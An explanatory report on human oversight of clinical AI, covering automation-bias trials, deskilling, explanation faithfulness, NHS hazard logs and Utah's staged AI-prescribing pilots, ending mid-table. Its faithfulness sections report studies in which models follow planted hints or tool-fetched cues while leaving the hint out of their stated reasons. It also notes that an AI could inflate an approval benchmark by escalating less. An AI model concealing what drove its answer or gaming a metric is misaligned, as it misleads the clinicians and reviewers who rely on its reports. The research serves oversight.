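Researchers need to know where the errors are to measure how well clinicians catch them, and the simplest way is to plant them. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

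Physicians who got the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so the effect was probably larger in the three with flawed recommendations. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

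The trial had no group working without AI. Part of the gap must therefore come from good advice helping the other group, and we can't tell how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done unaided. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on breathing failure did include that baseline, and clinicians made fewer correct treatment decisions when they saw wrong AI predictions than when they worked without AI. Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that clinicians will reliably notice when an AI is wrong. It is less clear how often they miss errors in practice, because real errors are rarer than one case in two and some will be cruder than the ones researchers design.

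In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the wider evidence. Mammogram readers also did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Showing physicians a warning alongside an AI recommendation might help when training is not enough. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the interval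 runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

This is encouraging, but the light is really a second AI check. It worked on errors that people had inserted, which other models may find easy to spot. If all the models share a misconception, the light will be green and the physician may become more confident in the mistake. The trial also tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so the accuracy figure may have contributed little. (Showing the reviewer an explanation is another popular remedy, with problems of its own.)

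### Good advice that clinicians reject

False overrides have had less attention, perhaps because an ignored suggestion is harder to notice than a copied mistake. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised physicians to work through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

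A physician who had copied the model's answers would have outperformed nearly everyone in the trial. The trial did not count how often physicians overrode the model, so some may have asked it the wrong questions rather than rejected correct answers. Still, the pattern fits the NOHARM experiment, in which physicians often left an AI's good suggestions out of their plans. It also fits a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The same article reports that people distrusted algorithmic advice in roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject, even after being told it was more accurate than they were, and that highly trained experts distrusted it most.

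Physicians trust AI both too much and too little, possibly because they usually judge an output by whether it looks plausible to them. This would lead them to accept fluent errors and reject correct but surprising diagnoses. If so, telling clinicians to be more sceptical would make them catch more errors but also override more correct outputs, and with an accurate AI the extra false overrides could outweigh the extra catches.

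Results are better for narrow visual tasks. Sánchez found that AI support improved clinicians' performance in randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points to a spot and the clinician can look at it again. Clinicians have no similarly quick way to check a recommendation about what to do next.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch an error only if she could have done the task reasonably well herself. Relying on AI may also erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor withdraws the camera. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

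Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, examines a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

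The study compares two periods, and something other than the doctors' skill may have changed between them. More of the later patients were men, but men tend to have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. Zhou raises two more serious concerns. The later patients examined without AI may not have been chosen at random, so they may have been at lower risk. The study also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and doctors find less when they hurry. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

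Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to a machine that marks growths, and so look less carefully when it is off. In a separate experiment, people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. The result for the patient is the same either way, but lapsed attention should be easier to restore than lost skill.

Later work supports the milder interpretation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than the adenoma detection rate.

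| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, after adjusting for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other examinations, and that any such effect fades once the software is gone. If they are right, this is more reassuring for a hospital planning to switch its AI off than for one that uses AI every day and expects its doctors to cope during an outage.

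The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and everyone in that group was gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill. A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection did not decline over three years of AI use. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but growing experience could hide a loss there as well. None of these studies tested whether doctors get worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, the skill that review depends on.

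### Is a clinician in the loop a real safeguard?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues think regulators have relied too heavily on clinicians. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive needless and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI was right, the delay will have harmed the patient, and the endocrinologist may be liable.

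They argue that review assumes clinicians can look after patients while detecting errors in complex systems whose workings they can't see. Many clinicians are already at the limit of their time and attention. Calling them the safeguard therefore moves responsibility for the AI's safety from its developer to the clinician, without giving the clinician any better way to ensure it.

The thyroid case also shows that the two kinds of mistake have different consequences for the reviewer. Accepting a false alarm takes little effort and is easy to defend afterwards, whereas overriding it takes work and leaves her open to blame if she is wrong. A sensible doctor in that position might order the biopsy even when she is fairly sure the AI is wrong. Her catch rate would then be low for reasons unrelated to automation bias, and training in AI would not raise it.

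Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen are less pessimistic in a commentary that Duke Health summarises in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. They agree that a clinician's involvement is not enough by itself, but argue that review can protect patients if the reviewer knows how the system behaves and has enough time to check its output, the authority to reject its advice, and a practical way to step in. They say the hospital has to provide these conditions from the time it buys a system until the system is retired, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

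The conditions match failures in the studies. The clinicians in Boston who never opened the transcript lacked time. The endocrinologist has formal authority, but using it is burdensome. Reviewers in the AMIE cockpit could send a message or request another consultation, but could not make a phone call. Knowledge is hard to supply, because general training in AI did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following bad advice. A reviewer probably needs to know where the particular system tends to fail, such as which drugs it forgets or which patients it misjudges.

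The four conditions look necessary, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, had relevant training and were completely free to ignore the AI, yet its flawed advice still lowered their scores. I would put more weight on a direct measurement than on a hospital's assurance that its reviewers meet the conditions.

A hospital could measure how often reviewers miss errors by slipping drafts with known errors into the review queue, along with drafts that experts have confirmed as correct, and blocking both from reaching patients. Without planted errors, a clinician who reviews 20 drafts a day from an AI with a 1% error rate would see about one real error a week, and nobody would know which ones she missed.

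## Explanations as a check on AI recommendations

Many developers attach an explanation to an AI's output so that the clinician reviewing it has something to check. The FDA has encouraged this, asking developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. However, "explanation" can mean three different things, and a hospital may have one kind but lack the kind it needs.

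### Highlights, rationales and records

Suppose a woman has a urinary infection, and an AI drafts a prescription for trimethoprim, a common antibiotic. She also takes methotrexate for arthritis. Together, the two drugs can stop her bone marrow from making enough blood cells, which can be fatal.

A highlight marks the inputs that most influenced the output. For a risk score, a method called SHAP takes the difference between the patient's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. If the average risk is 3% and a patient's is 15%, SHAP might attribute seven of the 12 percentage points to her lactate level, four to her heart rate and one to her age. For an image, the highlight is usually a heatmap over the scan. Clinicians see highlights next to the result, and developers combine thousands of them to look for inputs the model relies on too heavily. For the draft prescription,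 a highlight might mark the urine result and the patient's kidney function, but it could not mark methotrexate if the drug was missing from the data.

A written rationale is an LLM's stated reasons for its recommendation. Reasoning models also write a longer chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer, which the user may never see. Clinicians and patients can read a rationale without training, and it can expose a factual mistake. For example, a doctor who knows about the methotrexate will notice if the rationale wrongly lists the woman as taking no interacting medicines. But the model also generates the rationale, so it may be wrong about what produced the recommendation.

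The third kind is a record that lets an investigator retrace the decision. Ordinary software stores the data the AI received, the documents it retrieved, the model version, the output and the clinician's response. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) recommends also keeping each version of the prompt and guardrails, because a change to either can alter the rationales without affecting apparent accuracy. A record gives little insight into the model's internal workings, but it would show whether the AI overlooked methotrexate in the data or was never given that information. In the second case, a better model would have made the same mistake.

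### Heatmaps and biased predictions

The best-known experiment on highlights dates from before LLMs were common in clinics. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician saw written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

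The clinicians handled two cases alone and six with AI predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the AI. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted features such as bone density, which reflects age, instead of the lungs.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI (percentage points) | 95% interval |
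|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased AI, heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of accuracy, but the interval for that effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

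Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the flawed heatmaps, since the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease. They did not, possibly because a heatmap shows only a location. The clinician has to work out that a highlighted collarbone means the model is estimating age, while also thinking about the patient. The experiment was also an online survey of fairly young clinicians, who may have studied the images less carefully than they would at work.

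### Experiments with written rationales

An LLM can describe its reasons in words, which ought to be easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

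Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to identify the AI's errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses offer less support for that:

| What GPT-4 provided | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25% to 31% |
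| Five possible diagnoses | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying text was also wrong.) Reasoning did far better than the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Part of the higher score came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The reasoning had no significant effect in cases where every format was equally right or wrong, but it kept an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors, so it is still unclear whether the reasoning itself helps.

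Citations are meant to give the reader something outside the model to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions alone. They then looked at an AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

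Most of the harmful changes happened when physicians thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer. Physicians who had started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions when they found no source supporting the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random. Physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer may have been quicker to see support for it.

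AI answers that appear to be supported are normally more likely to be correct. The AI was right on 93% of the questions for which most of the physicians who checked found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. A clinician who relies on apparent support will usually do well, but the errors they miss will be the ones that look best supported.

Other work also suggests that explanations make people more inclined to agree. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which AI explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations contained errors. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians who saw reasoning traces still relied on some wrong answers and distrusted some correct ones.

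### Testing whether reasons are faithful

Physicians in these experiments could judge only whether the reasons were plausible, not whether they were faithful, meaning that they reported what actually produced the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation. If the age-biased model could write "pneumonia is likely because the patient is 84", that explanation would be faithful, and very useful because it would reveal the fault in the prediction. A paragraph about fever and cough would sound better but hide that fault.

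Researchers usually can't read the true cause of an answer from inside a large model, so they change the input and watch what happens. One test removes something the explanation cites. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied it to six models on 150 medical exam questions:

1. The model answers the question and names five clinical concepts behind its answer.
2. The researchers remove one of the concepts from the question and ask again.
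3. If the answer changes, they count the concept as a cause of the original answer.
4. They restore the concept and repeat the test with the next one.

Asked about a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Removing the facial features from the question did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. Across all the models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this removal test. The rate was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

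A simpler reading is that many cases contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis. A good physician who had used them all would also stick to her answer if one were missing. Chance would have changed some answers whatever the researchers removed, because the models gave a consistent answer in only about 88% of runs on average when asked the same question ten times. Wrong answers are probably less stable, which could explain why they appear more faithful.

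*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with the same problem. The researchers blanked out, one at a time, the passages that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted in their reasoning, and the answer changed in about 10% of cases. They call this a lower bound because the test misses findings that matter only in combination.

### Planted hints

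In the other common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues took 100 medical exam questions and added a line to each naming a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. Claude still chose the hinted option 80% of the time, so mentioning the hint did not prevent the error.

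In a clinic, the hint could be a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis. The AI might adopt that diagnosis but cite only the patient's symptoms in its rationale. A doctor who read the letter and the rationale might think two independent sources agreed, when the AI had followed the letter.

Those three models wrote a few short reasons on request. Reasoning traces contain more, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found in tests of 12 open-weight reasoning models on general-knowledge and science questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The average was 53.9% for hints that cited an expert's opinion, the most likely kind in medicine.

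Much of this disclosure never reaches the user. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A hospital that shows clinicians only the final answer may therefore be leaving out the most informative part of the explanation, though few clinicians would have time to read a full trace for every patient.

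The rates at which models acknowledge hints are hard to compare across tests. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, partly because the new hints were blunter. Scoring the same answers by another method raised the average across all the models from 70% to 83%.

The source of a hint also affects whether a model discloses its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's opinions, either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as emails. All 15 were less likely to state that they were tailoring an answer when the hint came through the tool. The questions covered topics such as politics and ethics, not medicine. But clinical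 AI gets much of its information by fetching records, so hospitals would do well to run the test on their own systems.

Some researchers think hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A rationale might omit one influence and report the others correctly, as a doctor's note usually does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. If so, the steps a model shows for a complicated dose calculation deserve more trust than the reasons it gives for an obvious diagnosis.

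### The dispute over explainability

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, 2021) argues, according to Afolabi and colleagues, that highlighting shows which inputs mattered to a model's output but not what the model has learned about them. A clinician fills that gap with her own medical knowledge. If a heatmap covers the lower left lung, she may assume the model has detected an infection there, although it could be responding to a tube or a scanning artefact. The explanation then reassures her whether or not the model is right.

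On this view, validation should be the main safeguard. A hospital that tests a system on enough of its own patients can measure how often the system is wrong, and for whom, without knowing how it works. Jabbour drew a similar lesson from the 2023 experiment and called for researchers to find biased behaviour through careful validation before deployment.

Defenders of explanations reply that validation finds only the problems somebody thought to measure. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney and obstetric clinicians used a system that displayed its reasoning, and several noticed faults. One pointed out that the system had flagged a digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. Another questioned how it filled in missing values. These observations are useful, but interviews cannot show how many faults the clinicians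 missed.

Explanations also make it possible to contest a decision. A patient cannot tell from an accuracy of 95% whether the AI is wrong in her case. If it advises against surgery because of a heart attack she never had, she can correct the record only if she knows the reason. Similarly, an AI fixes far more of its errors when a reviewer explains what was wrong.

The third defence, from Gigiu, is that explanations can help incident investigators determine whether a failure came from faulty data, bias or an unstable model. This argument is most convincing when investigators use the stored record. If they asked an LLM afterwards why it recommended trimethoprim, it would produce new text that might have little to do with the original decision.

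The two sides disagree less once it is clear who will read the explanation. The heatmaps that failed to warn clinicians, who were trying to diagnose a patient, would probably have alerted a developer examining the model, who could look at hundreds of them and see bones highlighted every time. Even at the bedside, an implausible explanation is a good reason to doubt a recommendation, but a plausible one is a poor reason to accept it, because models readily produce plausible reasons for wrong answers. Hospitals therefore have to base their trust in a system on validation, and explanations are most useful for finding where it fails.

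### Hazard logs and safety cases

Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only one decision. A hospital also needs to know what could go wrong across the whole service, including the data, the software and the staff. In the NHS, two standards set out how to identify these risks for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products.

Both require a hazard log, which lists the ways a system could harm patients, the controls against each, and the evidence that the controls work. The log supports the clinical safety case, which is the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinical safety officer oversees the process, which continues after launch.

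The standards date from 2013 and assume software that always gives the same output for the same input. They do not specify what evidence a developer should provide about how an AI reaches its outputs. Gigiu proposes to add explanations to the existing documents at five points:

| Stage | Explanation evidence | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | The inputs that matter most across many patients | Hazard log |
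| Validation | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical reasoning | Risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Tests of whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Release | A summary that links the findings to each remaining risk | Clinical safety case |
| After launch | Checks for changes in the explanations over time | Surveillance reports |

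The paper illustrates this with a simulated sepsis model. SHAP results for many patients show that the model relies too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms. In response, the team records a hazard, adds training data, retrains the model and repeats the analysis.

Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and as a supplement to tests of performance and bias. That caution is justified because SHAP's results can vary with how it samples the data. Nobody has yet tried the framework in a live NHS service.

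The proposal is weaker for LLMs. It would use summaries of a model's chain of thought to make its reasoning verifiable, but the hint tests show that such text can omit the factor that decided the answer. Sensible rationales would therefore add little to a safety case. A more informative test would be to change a fact in the patient's record and check whether the recommendation changes as it should.

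### A hazard-log entry for a missed drug interaction

The trimethoprim example shows what such an entry could contain. All the figures here are invented, including the severity scale.

Suppose an AI drafts prescriptions for urinary infections at a group of general practices. Each year, 100 of the patients take methotrexate, and the AI would give them all trimethoprim if it did not account for this. For 80 of them, methotrexate is on the practice's medication list. The other 20 get it from a hospital clinic, and it is recorded only in scanned letters that the AI does not receive.

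To test the AI, the developer adds methotrexate to the medication lists in 200 test records. The AI switches to a safe antibiotic in 190 of them and still recommends trimethoprim in 10, or 5%. It would therefore make about four dangerous recommendations a year among the 80 patients with complete medication lists, plus 20 among the others.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The AI drafts trimethoprim for a patient who takes methotrexate |
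| Possible harm | Bone marrow failure and life-threatening infection |
| Cause A | Methotrexate is on the medication list, but the AI overlooks it |
| Cause B | Methotrexate is missing from the medication list |
| Risk before controls | Severity 5 out of 5; about 24 dangerous drafts a year (4 from cause A, 20 from cause B) |
| Control for cause A | A rule-based checker blocks the draft if both drugs appear |
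| Control for cause B | Staff ask every patient about medicines from a hospital before the AI runs, and add them to the list |
| Further control | A general practitioner approves each prescription |
| Evidence | The 200-record test; a test of the checker on the same records; an audit in which the question identified 16 of 20 hospital-supplied drugs |
| Risk after controls | Severity 5 out of 5; about 4 dangerous drafts a year, all from cause B |
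| Record kept | The medication list the AI received, its draft and rationale, the checker's result and the practitioner's decision |
| Owner | Clinical safety officer, who reviews the entry after any incident or change of model |

The final estimate does not count the practitioner's approval as a safeguard, because nobody has measured how often practitioners would catch this error. It also assumes the checker works every time the list is complete.

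The 200-record test can also test whether the AI's rationales are faithful. Suppose the rationale named methotrexate in only 150 of the 190 cases in which the AI switched drugs. In the other 40, the AI gave safe advice without mentioning the reason for it. The safety officer should warn practitioners not to treat a rationale as a complete list of the interactions that influenced the AI's recommendation.

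Better explanations of the model would still address only cause A, which accounts for four of the 24 dangerous drafts. The other 20 come from missing data. For those patients, the AI could give an entirely faithful rationale and still recommend a dangerous drug. After an incident, an investigator could use the stored medication list to tell the two causes apart.

The safety case then has to justify accepting four dangerous drafts a year or show that the practices can reduce the number further. The officer would need to know how often practitioners make the same mistake without the AI. The new system may be an improvement if they prescribe the combination ten times a year, but if they do so only once, the practices should find a better way to obtain the hospital's medication data before switching the AI on.

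## Releasing in stages with pass marks

A safety case supports a particular use, and developers rarely start with enough evidence to justify letting an AI treat every patient unsupervised. Staged release therefore begins with few patients and close supervision. The AI gets wider use or lighter supervision only after it passes a gate, which is a test with a pass mark set in advance.

Suppose an AI that renews prescriptions makes a dangerous error in one request out of 200. If a health service immediately let it handle 10,000 requests a year, the AI would make about 50 such errors in the first year. If a physician had to approve the first 250 renewals, she would probably encounter one of these errors in time to stop the prescription. But there is a 29% chance that the first 250 requests would contain no dangerous error, and the AI would then move to lighter supervision with the fault uncorrected.

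### The parts of a stage

A stage needs five things settled before it begins. For the AI that drafts prescriptions for urinary infections, they might look like this:

- **Scope:** the AI may draft prescriptions for women aged 18 to 65 with an uncomplicated infection, from a list of three antibiotics.
- **Supervision:** a general practitioner approves every draft.
- **Pass mark:** reviewers find no dangerous draft among the first 1,000 and endorse at least 97% of them.
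- **Owner:** the clinical safety officer decides whether the AI has passed. The vendor and the manager who bought the system do not.
- **Way back:** one dangerous prescription in a later stage returns the AI to full approval.

It is safer to set the pass mark before seeing the results, because someone who chooses it afterwards can pick a measure that the AI happens to meet. It is also safer to change one thing at a time. If the practices started including pregnant women on the same day that they stopped approving every draft, they could learn little about the second stage from the results of the first.

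The US state of Utah uses staged release for AI that prescribes. In its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of AI Policy asks companies to describe their phases, the benchmarks for moving between them, and how they would go back a phase if performance declined or patients came to harm. Companies can propose benchmarks, but the Office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

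### Utah's agreements

Utah's legislature created the Office in 2024. The Office and the relevant regulator can together relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. Three of the Office's agreements let AI issue prescriptions under a staged rollout, and their published terms are detailed enough to compare.

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, reports that it covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks up her latest prescription in a national database, and a chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI then approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or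 sends the request to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants.

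Nolla Health's AI goes further because it can start a treatment. It assesses adults with acne using face photographs and answers to structured questions, then chooses from a short list of skin treatments. Hard stops exclude patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews 192 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Issues new prescriptions for mild and moderate acne |
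| Approval before release | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Pass mark for moving on | No number | Agreement above 98% | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops |
| Review afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Every one of the next 1,000 requests | Next stage, covering 500 patients |
| Pass mark for moving on | No number | Agreement above 99% | No published number |
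| Long-term sampling | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

Nolla's column combines two accounts that do not fully agree. The patient numbers come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which describes approval by one physician, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. The pass marks and the monthly sample come from the Utah Office of AI Policy, which describes approval by two independent physicians, then weekly reviews. The Office also expects the AI to show its agreement rate "across hundreds of cases" before moving to the next stage, which would be hard to do with 100 patients.

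Nolla's pass mark is lower than Legion's even though starting a treatment is a bigger decision than continuing one. This may be reasonable, because an ill-chosen acne cream usually does less harm than an antidepressant that someone should have stopped taking, and physicians may disagree more often about which of several acceptable creams to use.

The pilots also differ in how the AI returns to closer supervision. In pilots such as Nolla's, a severe adverse event immediately suspends autonomous prescribing and returns the AI to full physician review. The company must report the event within 24 hours. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic step. The Office can demand a plan to fix the problem if the company fails to meet its obligations, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Because ending a whole programme is drastic, officials might hesitate to do so over a moderate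 problem that an automatic return to the previous phase would have handled.

### Measures without pass marks

Doctronic's agreement lists "benchmarks" for each phase but sets no required number for any of them, so Doctronic would not breach these terms if physicians agreed with its AI 70% of the time. The first-phase benchmarks are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed.

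The Utah Office of AI Policy says that an AI ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter supervision, and that missing a benchmark stops its advance. The pilot agreement for Doctronic, the Office's first prescription pilot, sets no such benchmark. Instead, the Office must approve the move to the second phase.

Leaving the decision to officials lets them consider what the disagreements were about. One wrongly renewed blood thinner should count for more than ten requests for extra information. But officials have to make that judgement after seeing the results, with a company waiting for the answer.

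The approval rate is an odd benchmark for safety because an AI can raise it by approving requests that it should have escalated. The Office says that its agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, which is hard to reconcile with a benchmark score that rises when the AI escalates less.

Two accounts of Doctronic's second phase also differ from the signed agreement, under which physicians review every decision for 1,000 patients in that phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases during the phase. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also omits the full review, describing a sample of about 10% immediately after approval of the first 250 renewals.

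Skipping that stage would remove much of the protection. If one renewal in 200 had a dangerous error, 1,000 renewals would contain about five. Physicians who reviewed every renewal could catch each one, but a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

### Doctronic's first five months

Results from the first five months appeared in May 2026, and Fierce Healthcare reported the main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the others, which then went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered.

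In January, a state spokesperson had cited a higher figure, saying in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) that Doctronic's recommendations matched those of physicians in more than 99% of cases. The figure probably comes from a study described in Doctronic's proposal, in which the AI's treatment plans aligned with clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Those patients had new complaints rather than renewal requests, so the study was a poor guide to how often physicians would endorse a renewal.

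Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% mark if only the first physician's verdict counted (91%), but pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%). It would fail Legion's 98% mark either way.

The 91% figure is probably an underestimate. A request for more information does not mean the renewal was wrong, and in most of these cases the second physician thought the request was unnecessary. Physicians also disagree with one another, so even a perfect AI would not reach 100%.

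But the second review could only raise the score. As far as the published description shows, a second physician looked at a recommendation only when the first had questioned it, so nobody had a chance to object to one that the first had approved. Suppose a second physician had reviewed all the recommendations and been exactly as strict as the first, also endorsing 91 out of 100. The results would be:

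| | Second physician endorses | Second physician questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician endorses | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| First physician questions | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

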